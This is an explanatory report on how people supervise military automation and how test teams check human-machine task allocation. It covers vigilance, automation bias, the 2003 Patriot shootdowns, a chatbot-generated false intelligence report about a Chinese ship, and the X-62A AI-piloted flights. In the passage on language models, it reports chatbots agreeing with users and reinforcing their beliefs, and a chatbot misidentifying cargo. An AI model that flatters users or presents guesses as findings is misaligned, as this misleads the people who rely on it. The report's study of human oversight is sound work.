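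Observers who watched alone for two hours missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour, then 26, 27 and 28 per cent in the next three half-hours. Most of the decline came within the first hour, so shortening a shift from eight hours to four would not prevent it. Alternating half-hour watches with half-hour rests largely prevented it.

Fatigue may explain missed errors better than boredom does. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) concluded in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* that watching for rare signals is tiring because it takes continuous effort, so an operator who looks idle may be working quite hard.

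Reviewers still disagree about what declines. Observers may become worse at telling signals from other events, or they may simply become more reluctant to report one. Psychologists separate the two with a measure of sensitivity:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose the base's operator challenges 84 per cent of wrong labels and 5 per cent of correct ones early in a shift, then 72 per cent and 2 per cent later. Sensitivity is 2.64 both times. The operator can still tell good labels from bad ones just as well but now wants more evidence before objecting, so clearer instructions about when to object might help more than a rest. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argue that many apparent losses of sensitivity are doubtful because observers in modern experiments raise so few false alarms that the measure becomes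 unreliable. To calculate sensitivity, a test team has to record needless objections as well as missed errors.

People are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for a target, as baggage screeners do. They missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. If the base's software mislabels one track in 200, and 48 tracks arrive in a quiet shift, the operator meets a wrong label about once every four shifts. Improving the software would make errors rarer, and the operator would probably miss a larger share of them.

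### Losing track while the automation works

Someone can watch a screen attentively and still not understand what it shows. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions for a car, either manually or with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. Depending on the participant, the system offered advice, acted with the participant's consent, acted unless the participant vetoed it, or decided everything. The system then failed, and all participants had to decide without it.

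After the automation failed, people who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked manually. Their answers to questions about the situation showed that they were slower because they understood less of what the information meant, although they perceived no less of it. The loss of understanding was smaller when people kept more control over decisions. Endsley and Kiris attributed this loss mainly to people passively receiving an answer instead of actively working it out.

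At the base, the operator might correctly report that track 4 is labelled "hostile" and is 900 metres away, yet fail to connect it with the survey flight that a neighbouring unit mentioned ten minutes earlier. A tester who asks only what is on the screen would miss this failure, so it is better to ask, "Which of these could be ours, and why?"

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments, so it gives a broader view of the effect than one navigation task with volunteers. As automation took over more of the work, people performed better and had a lower workload while it functioned normally, but when it failed they performed worse and understood less of the situation. This harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. The base's software chooses which drone to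 shoot, so it is in the higher-risk category.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. In a hypothetical comparison, the base tries one version of the software that only labels tracks and another that also selects targets.

| | Labels only | Labels and selects targets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outcomes when the software is right | 94% | 98% |
| Correct outcomes when the software is wrong | 80% | 50% |
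| Overall, if the software is wrong once in 200 tracks | 93.9% | 97.8% |

Compared with the first version, the second gains about 4 correct outcomes per 100 tracks when the software is right and loses 0.15 when it is wrong, a ratio of about 27 to 1. Its overall accuracy is therefore higher, but that figure counts all mistakes equally. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is more than 27 times as bad as a routine mistake, the base should choose the first version.

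Experienced crews may not follow the pattern. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator and did not find it. Professionals work in teams, know the plant and have procedures for failures, while most of the experiments behind the meta-analysis used simpler tasks. The meta-analysis still gives a military program a strong reason to test its crews with failing automation, though it is a weak basis for predicting how much worse they will do.

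### Relying too much on the machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its reliability justifies. It leads people to miss problems because the machine didn't flag them, and to follow recommendations that other evidence contradicts. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task an aid that prompted them when something needed a response. When the aid failed to prompt them, they responded correctly 59 per cent of the time. Participants with the same gauges but no aid responded correctly to the same events 97 per cent of the time.

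In a related experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) identified conditions that encourage this. Participants flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while automation monitored the engines. They caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. When monitoring the engines was their only job, they missed very few. The base's operator has other jobs, and people tend to stop checking software that works well night after night.

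Some of this neglect is reasonable. When one label in 200 is wrong, the operator spends nearly 27 minutes on checks for each error found. Neville Moray objected that researchers often call people complacent just for missing something, when even someone who divided their attention perfectly would miss some events. Before blaming operators, a tester should work out how often they ought to have looked, given their other tasks.

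Most of these experiments were small and had little to do with the military. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from either a human or an AI aid. The survey described some aids as more thoroughly tested than others.

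In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a superficial grasp of a subject overrate their understanding. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was, how much people trusted AI in general and how competent the aid was said to be. If soldiers behave similarly, a short introductory course on AI could make them more confident without making them better at catching its errors.

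It is an open question whether military operators respond to automated advice as the public does. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair substitute because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and there is no reason to expect them to approach the task differently. That is plausible for initial attitudes to advice, but less convincing for crews who have drilled with one system for months, are accountable for the result and have seen the system fail. General knowledge of AI also differs from knowing that a particular system confuses large birds with drones.

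Professional experience seems to help people catch machine errors, but not reliably. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced group rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI rating was right, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

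Language models add a further difficulty because they give their answers in fluent prose, with reasons. Defense One (2026) describes a January study from the Wharton business school, which found that people using such models spent less and less time checking results or applying their own judgement, and sometimes relied on an answer they knew was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". A February paper from Princeton found that a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users gave them false confidence and reinforced what they already believed. If an analyst suspects that a ship is carrying weapons, a chatbot could repeat that suspicion as if it were a finding.

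Both studies concern users of language models in general. Intelligence analysts are trained to weigh sources and have professional reputations to lose, but they also face deadlines, and there is little public evidence on the net effect of these factors.

Designers want trust calibration, a match between how much a person trusts a system and how reliable it is in the circumstances. At the base, a well-calibrated operator would quickly accept a "hostile" label on a small quadcopter but doubt the same label on something with wings. An operator who trusts every label 99 per cent, because the software is right 99 per cent of the time overall, is well calibrated on average but trusts the labels on winged objects too much.

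### Losing skills through disuse

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, choosing the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who reported letting their minds wander while the automation flew tended to do worse at these tasks.

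Supervisors depend on those mental skills. The base might schedule an hour of manual aiming each month and still leave its operators out of practice at identifying drones from the camera picture, which they must be able to do to dispute the machine's label.

Such a loss may set in quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent about three months after. The study was observational, so a heavier caseload or a different mix of patients could explain part of the drop. The result is still worrying because each doctor had performed more than 2,000 procedures.

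The engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the supervisors of early automated plants had learnt the work by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. For the same reason, a first trial at the base with operators who crewed the older gun could look much better than a trial five years later.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

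The best-documented military case involves Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and was made worse by an organisational habit of using automatic settings by default.

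On the night of 22–23 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Kevin Main and David Williams. According to the Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, the Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for that category were broad because they covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, rather than only those Iraq was likely to have.

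The crew saw a symbol for a missile heading straight at them. They sent an identification signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. The board thought the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted identification mode. Its communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had no full picture of the air traffic around them.

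The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The board found that if they had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and included little on Iraq's actual weapons or on recognising false alarms.

The crew therefore had time, but little evidence against the label. Every source they could consult either supported it or gave no information. This was only partly automation bias. More clearly, the crew erred by treating the lack of a transponder signal as confirmation, which doctrine encouraged.

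On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, in his F/A-18 near Karbala. The system had displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* relates that the battery's launchers were on standby, which kept them from firing, until a commander saw the track and ordered them to "ready". The commander may have meant only to prepare them, but the system was in automatic mode, so it could then launch at once without anyone making a separate decision to fire.

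Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar after his own warning equipment indicated a threat. Nobody died, but the incident shows that people other than Patriot crews also relied on a machine's classification.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's electronic identification was poor, that too little of the air picture was shared, and that the system operated largely automatically, in a way designed for heavy missile attacks. But Iraq fired few missiles at targets Patriot defended. The system engaged nine, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in a thousand for a missile, crews would have faced 41 false missiles and nine real ones, so a missile symbol would have been wrong about four times out of five. Crews who had learnt that the software was "99.9 per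 cent accurate" would not have known that most missile symbols were false.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since its early development, gives the longest account of the human causes. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he criticises the Army for automating the system without adequately considering what supervising it would demand of crews. Training relied on routine drills, which teach crews how to carry out an engagement but not how to judge whether it makes sense. He argues that with an inadequately trained crew, the system is fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode. He also reports that operational tests had exposed the misclassification problem before the war, but the Army neither fixed it nor prepared crews for it. This last point is important for test engineers, because finding a fault does not protect anyone if operators are not told about it.

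### A false report about a Chinese ship

In a case from the 2026 war with Iran, several people apparently had far more time than the minute Patriot's crews had. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN exclusive published on 18 September, described an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring. The intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

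An analyst in special operations command had used a chatbot to examine the intelligence. According to CNN's account, relayed by the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and distributed it. Four sources said the military prepared to intercept the ship, and two of them said armed personnel were getting ready to board. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and discovered the error. One source called the analyst's report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

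Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that CNN could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters that supplied the information about the ship's manifest, did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to AFP in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The account therefore rests on anonymous sources. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspector-general investigations of this case and the Minab strike, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish either failure. Two House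 Democrats later cited the ship in a letter asking the White House for a briefing by 11 November, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, calls the episode an apparent textbook example of automation bias, but acknowledges that outsiders don't know exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or how the error came to light. The label fits if the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer without checking the manifest. Haste is another possible explanation, since intelligence officials told CNN that AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to produce more quickly (*How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, The Indian Express).

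Automation bias is a weaker explanation for the officers who planned the boarding, because they could hardly defer to a machine if they didn't know one was involved. They trusted the format, because a standard intelligence report normally means an analyst has weighed the sources. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty in their sources, but AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from. The analyst also used AI to write the report, which removed signs of doubt that a reader might have noticed.

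A person caught the error shortly before the boarding, which is some evidence for human review but weak evidence for relying on it so late. Whoever allocates the tasks could require every AI-generated claim to keep a label showing its origin as it passes from one user to the next. A tester could then plant a false claim at the start and see how far it gets and who notices it.

### Evidence for the remedies

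Patriot crews lacked practice with false alarms, so training on failures is an obvious remedy. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested it with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant with a diagnostic aid. Those who had experienced the aid's failures in training checked more information before accepting its advice. Telling the others only that it could fail had less effect. Even with the training, some participants still followed a false diagnosis. The base would also need to choose carefully which failures to include in training, because operators who practise with missed drones may become better at looking for them but no better at questioning a "hostile" label. Each software update could make the practice examples out of date.

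Showing people how uncertain a system is has improved their decisions in some studies but not in others. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots in a simulator a decision aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw continuously updated information about the aid's confidence were more likely to reverse a wrong decision and had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that showing an AI's confidence helped people calibrate their trust in it during a prediction task but did not by itself improve their decisions. Kim and colleagues (2024) found that when a language model's answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and answered more accurately.

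All this depends on the displayed confidence being accurate. If the base's software marks 100 tracks "90 per cent hostile", about 90 should be hostile. But machine-learning models can assign high confidence to objects unlike anything in their training data, so an unfamiliar winged drone might appear with a score of 97 per cent. The operator would then be less inclined to check the track just when a check is most needed.

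Explanations of AI advice are more popular than the evidence warrants. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with AI advice. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and the teams did no better than with a simple confidence score. A review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that explanations did not significantly improve how well people and AI performed together. An explanation can increase complacency because it looks like evidence that somebody has already checked the advice.

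However, when Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked people to solve mazes with AI help, explanations reduced undue reliance if they made an answer much easier to verify than to work out. At the base, a box around the four rotors in the camera picture would let the operator confirm "quadcopter" at a glance. A paragraph on why the flight path suggests hostile intent would take longer to read than the check itself, and the operator couldn't easily prove it wrong.

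Active tasks give the person monitoring a reason to keep thinking. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) returned an automated task to participants for ten minutes in the middle of a session. These participants then caught more of the automation's failures than people who had only monitored. Airports keep screeners active with software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, which makes targets less rare. The base could insert false labels in a similar way, but only if engineers could guarantee that the gun would never act on one and that a planted track would never distract operators from a real attack.

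A designer can also make the operator commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared several such "cognitive forcing" designs with ordinary explanations. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but participants liked them least, and they most helped people who already enjoyed effortful thinking. Entering an identification first also takes time. If it added 2 seconds to each 8-second check, six tracks a minute would take up all the operator's time and the queue would grow. The base could require this step on quiet nights, when the operator has time for it and attention is most likely to fade, and drop it when an attack begins.

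## How test teams examine an allocation

Suppose the developer has revised the system at the invented base. The veto period now lasts 12 seconds instead of 6, the console shows planned friendly routes beside each track, and a colleague answers the radio. The developer claims that one operator can now supervise the gun at six tracks a minute. A test team checks that claim on paper, then in simulation, then with operators at a console, and finally with an ordinary crew in the field, to find as many faults as possible while they are still easy to fix.

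### The developer's claim

The developer submits the allocation as part of an assurance case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is fit for a stated use. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends breaking each broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support them directly. It also recommends listing "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false. Part of the base's case might look like this.

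| Claim | Developer's evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The operator notices wrong labels | Console trial with planted errors | The operators knew that errors were coming |
| The operator can stop the gun within 12 seconds | Time stamps from the same trial | The trial used four tracks a minute, not six |
| No other task keeps the operator from watching | Task analysis | The colleague on the radio has to ask the operator about some calls |

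Testers then look for tasks that nobody holds. They go through every task in every state the system can enter, including failed states. For example, the crew has to reset the gun when it goes to Safe, and a horn calls a second soldier if the operator doesn't accept a handoff. That soldier has to leave another post, and the developer's table doesn't assign anyone to cover it. Testers also look for tasks with two holders. If both the operator and the colleague can enter friendly flights, each may assume the other has done it.

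Some faults are already in the written requirements. The department gives the example of a robot arm that must not touch objects but must also grasp a tool. The base's requirements could conflict in a similar way if the operator must check every track before the gun fires, but the gun must fire 12 seconds after each announcement, whether or not the operator has finished.

For each task and state, the team should record in a table who holds the task, who takes over if that person or machine fails, what information and controls the holder needs, and which software version the evidence comes from. Finding a blank cell at this stage takes almost no effort.

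### Hazard analysis

A system can be dangerous even when its task table is complete, as the Predator crash at Nogales showed. Many test teams therefore use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. They then ask how each command could cause harm and why a controller might give it wrongly or fail to give it. They sort unsafe commands into four kinds, shown here for the operator's stop command.

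| How a command can be unsafe | Example at the base |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The gun fires at a friendly survey drone |
| Someone gives it when it does harm | The operator stops the gun as a hostile drone closes in |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The signal reaches the gun after the first round has left |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The gun stays off for 90 seconds after the operator has resolved the error |

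Each row leads to several scenarios. The operator might fail to stop the gun because the label looked right, the colleague had not passed on a call, or the console had frozen. The team records every scenario with the design change or trial that will deal with it, so the analysis also serves as a list of faults to plant later.

A case study by Bowers and Thomas (2023), which the Department of Defense summarises, describes developmental tests in which a neural network, a kind of machine-learning program, was to fly an uncrewed aircraft. After the programme had completed its mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews, a team of experts applied STPA to the people and the software together. They found that some procedures for handing control between human and software were ambiguous, that the manoeuvre meant to make the aircraft safe during a transfer might be unsafe, and that the aircraft's protection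 against leaving its safe flight limits was inadequate. In all, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures.

This is good evidence that ordinary safety reviews can miss faults in the allocation. It doesn't show how many of the 50 issues would have caused an accident, and STPA gives no probabilities. The department also warns that the quality of the results depends heavily on the analysts. A team without an experienced operator could easily leave the phone out of its diagram.

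### Simulation

Simulation can show which of these scenarios are likely to matter. Test engineers use real people and equipment in live testing, real people with simulated equipment in virtual testing, and only computer simulation in constructive testing. The Department of Defense advises starting with mostly constructive tests and adding virtual and live parts as the system matures.

At the base, the first runs would vary how many tracks arrive, how tightly they cluster, how fast the simulated operator works and how long signals take to reach the gun. A search program can then concentrate on conditions where a small change greatly alters the result. Because waits grow steeply between 6 and 7.2 tracks a minute, most runs should fall in that range, with relatively few at two tracks a minute, where the operator will almost certainly cope.

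The team also simulates failures, such as a slow network, an invalid entry or two commands that arrive at once. These tests should include the noise and delays of real equipment. The department warns that testers who feed each component ideal inputs will overestimate how well the whole system works, because a small fault in sensing can grow through the later steps of the decision cycle. A classifier that works well on clean radar data may reclassify a drone several times in rain, and each change gives the operator something new to check.

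For each run, the team records the settings and software version, the operator's minute-by-minute utilisation, the longest wait and the share of stop commands that arrived in time. It also writes down what it expects real operators to do. If the model predicts a median response of 6 seconds and operators take 9, the team has to correct the model and repeat the runs before relying on them for rare events it can't stage with people.

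### Trials with operators and planted faults

In the next trials, real operators work at the console with simulated drones. A separate control panel lets the test director mislabel a friendly drone, freeze a camera picture or delay a signal without warning the operator. The log of one planted error might look like this, with times measured from the announcement.

| Time (seconds) | Event | Recorded by |
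|---|---|---|
| −20.0 | Software labels a friendly drone hostile | Software |
| 0.0 | Console announces the engagement | Console |
| 1.8 | Operator looks at the track | Eye tracker |
| 6.1 | Operator presses stop | Console |
| 6.4 | Gun cancels the engagement | Gun |
| 12.0 | Gun would have fired | Gun |

The operator noticed the announcement after 1.8 seconds, took another 4.3 seconds to understand, decide and act, and stopped the gun 5.6 seconds before it would have fired. If the team had recorded only that the intervention succeeded, it would not know how close the operator came to failing. The log also shows that the wrong label was on the screen for 20 seconds before the announcement, and the operator didn't look at it. If that happens in most trials, the operator is responding to announcements and not really monitoring the labels.

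These calculations require synchronised clocks. If the gun's clock runs half a second behind the console's, the gun can appear to have cancelled the engagement before the operator pressed stop. The log must also record who held each task at every moment, including informal transfers. If a colleague leans over and presses the button, the test has not confirmed the developer's claim that one person can stop the gun, because two people were involved.

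The team counts both missed interventions and needless ones. Suppose operators in a test face 40 wrong engagements and 200 correct ones. They stop 34 of the wrong ones and 10 of the correct ones, so they miss 15 per cent of errors and object needlessly to 5 per cent of correct engagements. Errors may be much rarer in service, which would make needless stops a larger share of the total. If only one engagement in 200 is wrong, operators with the same rates would stop about 43 wrong engagements and 498 correct ones in every 10,000. They would make nearly 12 needless stops for every useful one, and each needless stop would let a hostile drone come closer.

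Operators also have to anticipate what the machine will do. In its manual on operational testing, the Department of Defense requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. At the base, the team can freeze the simulation, ask the operator what the gun will do in the next ten seconds, and compare the answer with what happens when the simulation resumes. The team needs a baseline for the score, because if the gun holds fire after 80 per cent of the freezes, an operator who always answers "nothing" will be right 80 per cent of the time without understanding the system.

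What testers should examine also depends on the operator's role. For a person in the loop, the Department of Defense wants them to examine whether the interface supports an informed decision. For a person on the loop, they should test whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the operator, and whether the operator then responds effectively. With nobody in the loop, they should test whether the machine reliably stays within its commander's intent. The base needs all three kinds of test if its gun requires approval to fire in one zone, fires unsupervised in an empty field, and can be vetoed elsewhere.

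### Why logs, surveys and interviews belong together

Suppose three operators each stop the gun 6 seconds after an announcement. One recognised the survey drone, another distrusts every label on a winged object, and the third presses stop at every announcement and checks afterwards. Their logs for that trial are identical, but only the first operator is doing the job as the developer described it.

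A survey might separate the operators a little. The first may report a moderate workload and the third high time pressure, because stopping everything means a lot of restarting. But testers can't tell from a rating how the operator worked. An interview can show this, especially if the interviewer replays the recording and asks what the operator was looking at. Even then, people forget, and some will describe the procedure in the manual because they think the tester wants to hear it.

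The team should use each method to check the others. If an operator reports having compared every label with the camera picture, the eye tracker can confirm it. If the log contains a long, unexplained delay, the interview may reveal that the operator was waiting for a colleague to finish a call. The operator should complete the survey straight after the trial, before the interview reminds them of problems that had not seemed important at the time.

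Testers can collect similar evidence about the software through what the Department of Defense calls cognitive instrumentation. This means recording what the system perceived and how it reached a decision, so that engineers can tell whether a problem came from a bad sensor, a coding error or poor training data. At the base, such a record might show that the software had given a label low confidence while the console displayed it as certain, a problem that retraining the operator would not fix. The department acknowledges that these records can be overwhelming in volume and may still fail to explain an AI component's decisions.

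### What a run of successes can prove

Suppose the team plants 60 wrong engagements and operators stop all 60 in time. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. For a series of independent trials with no failures, the highest failure rate consistent with the result at 95 per cent confidence is:

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number of trials)

For 60 trials, this gives about 4.9 per cent. If operators really failed 4.9 per cent of the time, a team would see 60 successes in a row only about once in 20 attempts. A program can also start from the rate it wants to rule out and find how many failure-free trials it needs:

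trials needed = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − failure rate)

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

One failure in 60 trials raises the limit to about 7.7 per cent. A team that wants to show a failure rate below 1 per cent needs 473 trials if one of them fails, compared with 299 if none do.

The failure rate a program should aim for depends on how often operators will need to intervene. If the base's software wrongly selects one friendly drone a week, a failure rate of 4.9 per cent means the base will shoot down two or three a year, and a rate of 1 per cent means about one every two years. A tester can calculate these figures, but the commander has to decide which is tolerable.

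The formula assumes that each trial gives fresh information, which is rarely true of people. If six operators each complete ten trials, a slow operator will probably be slow in all ten. Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation between results from the same person, and adjust the number of trials:

effective trials = trials ÷ (1 + (trials per operator − 1) × correlation)

If trials by the same operator have a correlation of 0.2, the 60 trials are equivalent to only about 21 independent ones, and the highest plausible failure rate is roughly 13 per cent. Recruiting 60 operators for one trial each would avoid the problem, but few units can spare that many people. A team should at least report how many operators took part, because 60 successes in 60 trials is much weaker evidence from two operators than from twenty.

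People miss a larger share of errors when errors are uncommon, so frequent planted errors make operators look better than they will be in service. But if the team kept to the earlier rate of one wrong label every four shifts, 299 trials would take 1,196 shifts, or more than three years at one shift a day. As a practical compromise, the team can run most trials at a high error rate to measure speed, and a smaller set on long, quiet watches to measure how far performance drops. The team should report the two results separately, because an average would not reflect performance under either condition.

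Comparing two allocations can also take more trials than program staff expect. If operators catch 70 per cent of errors with one console and 85 per cent with another, the team needs about 120 planted errors on each console for an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. In a demonstration with ten errors on each, operators could easily catch more with the worse console.

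### Operational testing with an ordinary crew

Operators in console trials have often worked with the developer for months. Operational testers instead bring in soldiers from the kind of unit that will receive the system, give them only the standard training course, and have them run it with the real radar and real target drones. The test data should be unfamiliar too. The Department of Defense requires an independent data set that testers never share with the developer and that includes examples unlike those in the software's training data. At the base, these might be new types of friendly drone or birds that appear in the region only in spring.

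The team should include a sudden jump from four hours of almost empty sky to six tracks per minute, and score the first five minutes after the jump separately.

The test team then lets an opposing team attack however it likes, which testers call free play. A scripted trial contains only the attacks its author thought of. Free-play opponents might discover that jamming the link for one second sends the gun to Safe, and do it every time the crew completes a reset. Because no two sessions are alike, free play is a poor way to estimate a failure rate. It is much better for finding attacks that the scripted trials missed. After each session, the test team can turn the opponents' best ideas into repeatable trials.

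Observers record work that is on nobody's task list. They note who explains an alarm to the commander, who fetches ammunition during an attack, and how often the operator turns away from the screen to help. Software can't log most of this, so the team needs people in the room who know the allocation and can spot departures from it.

A test team can give a more detailed result than a single pass or fail. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems describes task-based certification, in which a machine qualifies for one task at a time, much as a person in training does. The base's gun might qualify to engage small quadcopters by day at up to four tracks a minute, and need the operator's approval for anything with wings. This reflects the evidence more accurately than a general pass. But the crew also has to watch for a fifth track or fading light. The software should probably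 enforce these limits, and the team would then have to test that function too.

### After the unit receives the system

The Department of Defense says that complete testing before use is often impossible and that many of the failures with the worst consequences are very rare. It therefore recommends that testing continue after a unit has accepted the system, with automatic logs, user feedback and teams that deliberately try to make the system fail. The department's operational-testing manual also requires a monitoring plan that identifies changes in the design or the environment that may call for new tests.

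Some operator work becomes visible only after a system has been in use. At a base where entering a friendly flight into the software takes 12 seconds and writing it down takes 3, observers might find after three months that operators keep a handwritten list of flights taped to the console. The shortcut is sensible, but the software has no record of those flights and keeps labelling some of them hostile. The log would show only that operators had stopped using the entry function. To learn why, someone has to visit, preferably at night and during an exercise, and ask about the list.

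A software update can invalidate earlier test results even if it improves the software. If the new version makes a different kind of mistake, such as labelling large birds hostile, none of the 299 successful interventions shows how operators handle it. In its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense says that rapid configuration changes undermine testers' ability to generalise from particular tests.

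Repeating every test after each update would take a lot of time. At ten planted errors an hour, 299 trials take about 30 hours at the console, so weekly updates would take up most of a crew's working week. One solution is code isolation, in which engineers separate safety-critical software from the rest. The Department of Defense says that a change to noncritical code then needs only limited testing. This works well for a program that prints maintenance reports, but it can mislead testers when the operator is part of the system, because a change that looks minor to a programmer may greatly affect the operator. For example, if an update moves the list of friendly flights to a second page, the gun's code is unchanged, but the operator may need 3 more seconds to understand each announcement.

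The base's team should therefore sort updates by their effect on the operator as well as on the software. If an update changes which errors occur, what the operator sees or how long an action takes, the team repeats the trials affected by that change. It should also keep the old version available, because the Department of Defense expects fielded systems to support a return to an earlier version or a safer mode if problems appear. Operators would need to practice going back to the old version too, since its errors would return with it.

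### AI pilots in the X-62A

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme followed much of this sequence with a fighter aircraft. It set out to have AI fly dogfights, or close-range air combat, and to study whether pilots would trust it. The programme used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and run experimental flight software. The US Air Force Test Pilot School in California flies the aircraft.

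The work began in simulation, where software from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five dogfights in August 2020. The software had perfect information about its opponent's position, which no real aircraft has. DARPA then moved to real flight in stages, and AI first flew the X-62A in December 2022. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, went on to offensive ones, and in September 2023 flew against a crewed F-16. In April 2024, DARPA announced that the two aircraft had come within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, but did not say which side had won.

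Experimental AI software flew the aircraft, while safety pilots on board monitored the software and could switch it off. The aircraft could also disengage the software automatically when it exceeded set limits and return control to a pilot, a form of runtime assurance. According to DARPA, the safety pilots did not need to switch the software off during the dogfights.

That is encouraging evidence about the software but much weaker evidence about intervention, because a flight on which nobody needs to intervene doesn't test intervention. To learn whether a safety pilot could recognise a dangerous manoeuvre and take over in time, the team would have to introduce faults deliberately, mostly in a simulator for safety. The safety pilots were also unusually well placed to supervise. They were trained test pilots, knew the plan for each flight, could feel the aircraft move and had little else to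 do. The base's operator, by contrast, has to supervise from a screen while handling a queue of tracks and a colleague's questions.

The programme also shows how quickly software changes can make test results out of date. The team flew 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Even 21 identical, successful flights could not rule out a failure rate of 13 per cent, and these flights differed, so testers cannot simply pool the results. The trials still worked as developmental tests of flight safety. They showed that a team can safely test changing AI in a crewed aircraft if it builds up slowly and keeps a trusted fallback.

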